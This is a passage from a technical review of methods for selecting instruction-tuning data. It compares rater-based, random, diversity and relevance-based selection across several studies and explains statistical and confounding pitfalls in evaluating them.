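IFD does not use a rater's scores, so the evaluation is not purely circular. But a researcher who had run only AlpacaEval would have recommended the method with the lowest average over all seven tests. The SQuAD result may make that method look worse than it is, because scoring against a reference answer of a few words can penalise a model for writing full sentences.

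A developer can reduce the problem by using a judge from another model family, although most judges may share some biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Blind comparisons by people and tests with answer keys are better checks. If the selected model leads only when a language model judges the answers, the developer should read some of them before believing the result. For AlpaGasus, the human comparison suggests that GPT-4 was not simply favoring answers that matched ChatGPT's preferences, but the modest benchmark gains give reason to doubt that the improvement was large.

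### Selecting from larger pools

Alpaca came from one model and contains many errors, so selecting from larger and more varied pools is a harder test. Xia and colleagues tested selection on OpenHermes2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with ChatGPT. They used six methods to select 10,000 examples at a time, then tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B on the selections. The benchmarks covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions, and did not depend on a judge's preferences.

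The team left out AlpaGasus and Deita because rating a million examples with a strong outside model would have cost too much. One of the six methods, SelectIT, does prompt a model for scores, but the models used as raters had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training set | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five draws | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
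| Random, range | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Best of the six methods | 59.6 | 53.5 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Longest examples from each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |

SelectIT did worse than the average random draw in all four cases. DiverseEvol, which selects examples unlike those already chosen, was the best of the six methods on OpenHermes, and ZIP, which selects text that is hard to compress, was the best on WildChat. When these two beat the highest-scoring random draw, they did so by less than a point, and none of the six beat it on OpenHermes with Llama 3.

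Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests, and no method was significantly better than random selection. The tests add little to the much stronger evidence from the five random draws, because they pooled scores from different benchmarks without matching them by benchmark. Qwen2's scores ranged from about 33 on one benchmark to 83 on another, and a gain of two points on every benchmark would be too small to detect against that spread.

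Training on the longest examples from each cluster of similar texts improved Llama 3's scores by about two to three points but made little difference for Qwen2. Xia and colleagues recommend this method especially for weaker base models. A rater that favors long responses could therefore have seemed successful with Llama 3 and useless with Qwen2.

Training Llama 3 on all of OpenHermes gave a still higher average, 57.2. The main difference was in mathematics, where the model trained on the full dataset scored 73.2 and those trained on random draws all scored below 60. Keeping only 1% of a large, varied pool can therefore discard useful training data, however the developer chooses that 1%. Ge and colleagues' finding that 1,000 Alpaca examples were nearly enough doesn't carry over to OpenHermes.

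Ivison and colleagues used a larger pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, an openly documented set of models and training data. They selected 326,000 examples with each method and tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection.

| Selection method | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| IFD | 35.7 |
| Hardest text for the model to predict | 36.6 |
| Text of middling difficulty to predict | 41.3 |
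| Random | 44.5 |
| Similarity to target tasks, NV embeddings | 45.3 |
| Random, drawn evenly from each source | 47.5 |
| Similarity to target tasks, GTR embeddings | 48.0 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture, chosen by people | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

The two random baselines are averages of three runs, while the other selection methods had one run each. Drawing evenly from each source raised the random baseline's score by 3 points, because the pool consists mostly of two large collections. Four of the six automatic methods scored lower than this balanced baseline. One of those four would have looked useful if it had been compared only with ordinary random selection.

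The best-performing method, RDS+, starts with a small set of sample questions and answers similar to those in the target tests. It runs these samples and every candidate example through a model and compares the numbers the model computes internally. It then goes through the samples in turn, each time choosing the most similar example still available. This favors examples relevant to the target tests. A quality rater usually gets no information about the tests, so it might give a poem the top rating when the developer needs arithmetic examples.

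Ivison and colleagues also ran RDS+ with samples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, instead of samples resembling the tests. The average stayed high, at 50.4, and they concluded that a good set of samples works for unseen tasks too. Results from their second pool cast doubt on this. With Llama 3.1 8B and data from Tülu 3, ordinary RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection 74.7, but RDS+ with the Arena Hard samples averaged only 67.3. The Arena Hard version had the highest AlpacaEval score, 84.5, but its scores on reading and multilingual questions were about 20 points lower than those of balanced random selection.

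These large studies show that selection methods that work well on small pools can fail on large ones, and a developer who uses a rater should expect the same risk. But neither study included a strong rater that scored examples from a prompt, so they can't show that GPT-4's ratings would have failed, let alone those of a 2026 model.

### A null result from 2026

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested selection while teaching models to reason in Greek. They scored training examples with a program that detects signs of real reasoning, such as trying an answer, checking it and backing out of a mistake. Backtracking counted for 40% of the score, checking and continuous prose for 25% each, and length for 10%. They then compared training on the 15,607 highest-scoring examples with training on 15,607 random ones. Before the experiment, they predicted that the selected examples would lead to a result more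 than 2 points higher. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random examples and 69.5 for the whole pool of 62,562.

They had also trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the initial values. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the weakest run, the model failed to put its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the gap came from formatting rather than reasoning.

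The standard deviation across these runs was 4.4 points, so detecting a true difference of half a point would take about 1,600 runs of each method. The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit from this kind of selection, but a smaller, useful benefit is still possible. The standard deviation is itself uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The selection score counted features of the text and did not judge whether the reasoning was correct, so this experiment also does not test strong raters.

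### Better data leave less to gain

Li and colleagues also reported positive results in 2026. They used DeepSeek-V3, or a small copy of it, to rank answers to mathematics and science questions, and models trained on the highest-ranked answers usually beat models trained on random answers. An answer to such a question can be plainly wrong, and a capable rater can detect that.

How many bad examples the data contains depends on the model that generated it. Suppose a rater removes 80% of the bad examples and mistakenly removes 10% of the good ones.

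| Bad examples before filtering | Bad examples after filtering | Reduction | Share of the pool discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.7% | 21.3 points | 31% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 3.8 points | 13.5% |

In the cleaner pool, the same rater has less than a fifth of the effect, and most of the examples it discards are good. It may also be less accurate there, because the errors a better generator still makes are probably harder to spot.

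This is consistent with the older experiments, in which Ge and colleagues' selection and Deita's ranking method both helped on weaker data but brought no real gain on better data.

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source program for generating and filtering training data. It stores the passage from which a model generated each answer and shows that passage to the judging model, which can then look for unsupported claims. By default, an answer needs a score of 0.7 out of 1 to pass, and the program tries to repair those that fail. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues recommend using a separate, usually stronger, model as the judge. They don't report how models trained on the program's output perform, so their account doesn't establish that this filter improves training.

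Even data written by a strong model can make another model worse. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used twelve systems, some built on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro or GPT-5.2, to turn books and web pages into questions and answers. They tuned models on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, with and without these new examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.1 on a revised version of MMLU after training on Dolly alone. Adding the new general examples lowered its score to between 47.4 and 52.9, depending on the system that made them. In finance, new examples from the same systems raised Llama's average from 15.1 to between 27.4 and 36.5.

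For Qwen2.5-7B, the same general examples made almost no difference. The score was 77.7 without them and 75.9 to 78.2 with them. A rater that reads an example but has no information about the model being trained would have to give it the same rating for both models. Liang and colleagues did not have these examples rated, and each system determined how many it produced, so the harm may have come partly from quantity or format. The result still illustrates that how good an example looks can be only loosely related to how much it helps in training.

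### What comparisons between datasets show

Researchers can also score whole datasets, rather than select individual examples, and check whether the high-scoring ones train better models. *OpenDataArena* did this in December 2025 with over 120 datasets and more than 600 training runs. For each measure, it calculated the rank correlation between the datasets' average scores and the performance of the models trained on them.

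Response length correlated with results at 0.81 in mathematics but −0.29 in code, where the team suggests that concise solutions are better. Question clarity correlated with results at −0.51 in mathematics. Question complexity predicted little. Measures that covered the question and answer together, including correctness and completeness, correlated positively with results fairly consistently.

These results seem to bear directly on LIFT's criteria. They support giving accuracy a large weight, and they cast doubt on the 40 points that an example can earn for its instruction. But a developer shouldn't conclude that choosing unclear mathematics questions, or the longest answers, would improve a dataset. Here is an invented case in which that advice would fail:

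| Dataset | Average response | Trained on the shorter half | Trained on the longer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by an old model | 200 tokens | 41 | 39 |
| B, by a better model | 1,000 tokens | 52 | 48 |
| C, by a reasoning model | 8,000 tokens | 68 | 62 |

Across datasets, response length correlates perfectly with the quality of the trained model, because the stronger models that wrote the responses happened to write more. Within each dataset, however, shorter responses are better, as a long response may mean that the model writing it got stuck.

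In every model Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested, answers with longer reasoning were more often wrong. Their base model was right 82.5% of the time when it used fewer than 400 words and 72.3% when it used more, presumably because hard questions lead to long attempts. Choosing its longest answers as training data would therefore raise the share of wrong ones.

The datasets also differ in age, subject and author. With the same base model, training on mathematics datasets from 2023 gave scores of around 35, and training on those from late 2025 gave about 56. During that time, developers increasingly used synthetic step-by-step reasoning, which is long. The link between length and scores could therefore reflect a better generator or a newer method. The negative result for clarity might have a similar cause if older datasets contain simple, clearly worded problems with short answers.

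The datasets are also not independent. The team traced 70 leading datasets to their sources and found that many reuse the same material. One collection of mathematics problems appears in 16 other datasets. The correlations therefore rest on less evidence than the same number of independent datasets would provide.

Dataset rankings may also change with the base model. The team compared how the same datasets ranked for Qwen2.5 and for its successor, Qwen3. In mathematics the rank correlation was 0.90, so the rankings were very similar. The correlation was only 0.28 in code and −0.32 in general instruction following. The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learned what the general datasets teach. A quality score that predicted results for one base model may need testing again on a newer one.

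### Predicting results before training

In July 2026, Liang and colleagues tested more directly whether a score computed before training can predict how well a dataset will work. They collected between 8 and 14 public datasets for each of six fields, tuned three base models on each dataset, and compared the results with the datasets' scores on 18 automatic measures. Several of these measures, including Deita's quality scorer, are small models trained to reproduce a language model's ratings. They scored each dataset by averaging the scores of its examples.

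No existing measure worked in every field. The absolute value of the average correlation for Deita's quality scorer ranged from 0.04 in law to 0.63 in medicine. Liang and colleagues report that the correlations for some measures changed sign between fields or base models, so selecting data by those measures would have favored the worse data. The Superfiltering method was the best predictor in finance but nearly useless in mathematics and science.

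Their own measure did better. It takes up to 5,000 examples from a candidate dataset and compares them with a trusted reference dataset from the same field. An embedding model turns each text into numbers, and a function $k$ gives the similarity of two texts. For a candidate set $A$ and reference set $B$, the distance $D$ is given by

$$D^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

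where each bar means an average over pairs. If the sets are alike, texts are as similar across the sets as they are within each one, and the distance is close to zero. The smaller the distance, the better the prediction for the dataset. This gave average correlations of 0.86 in mathematics, 0.77 in medicine and 0.72 in science, but it was weak in finance and law.

The makeup of the pools makes this success less surprising. Three of the ten datasets in the mathematics pool were about mathematics and the other seven were general, so a measure that only recognised the subject would already do fairly well. In finance and law, only one dataset in eight was about the subject. Like RDS+, the measure mainly tests relevance, and a developer can't use it to find out which of two similar mathematics datasets has more mistakes.

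Chance also has a large effect in pools this small. With eight datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 14 it must exceed about 0.53. A moderately useful measure would often miss these thresholds. Some useless measures would reach them by chance, since 18 measures, six fields and three models make 324 correlations. Liang and colleagues also didn't prompt a strong current model to rate the data. Their results are a reason not to trust an old scorer in a new field, but they don't show how well a better rater could do.

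Necula and colleagues avoided one weakness of comparing datasets by sorting examples within each dataset and training on separate thirds. Their best predictor was the ratio of response length to prompt length. The examples with the highest ratios were mostly short overall (in FLAN, 85.5% of them came from the third of the data with the shortest examples), so this result is not further evidence in favor of long responses.

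The typical response was also short. In FLAN, the median response had 24.5 tokens in the high-ratio third and 3 in the rest. In the other dataset, Natural Instructions, the medians were 9 tokens and 1. In many low-ratio examples, the model has to read a long passage and reply with "yes", "no" or "positive". The experiment therefore mainly shows that a model learns more per token from short questions with real answers than from long passages with one-word labels. It provides little evidence on whether a 600-word explanation is better than a 200-word one.

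The length ratio also helped to explain why examples whose responses closely matched their prompts in meaning had seemed useful in Natural Instructions. Nearly half of the high-ratio examples were among these close matches. When the researchers removed the closest matches from FLAN and sorted the rest by length ratio, the results hardly changed. A rater's scores could be tested similarly, by removing the longest responses and checking whether the top-rated examples still train a better model.

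The study does not fully meet the standards of a fair test, because the team ran each setup only once and compared the thirds with each other rather than with a random set. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, did not help choose the examples, which avoids circular evaluation, but it graded only 100 answers at a time and found no clear differences. Necula and colleagues advise against using the ratio as a universal filter, because it can undervalue short answers that are correct and useful.
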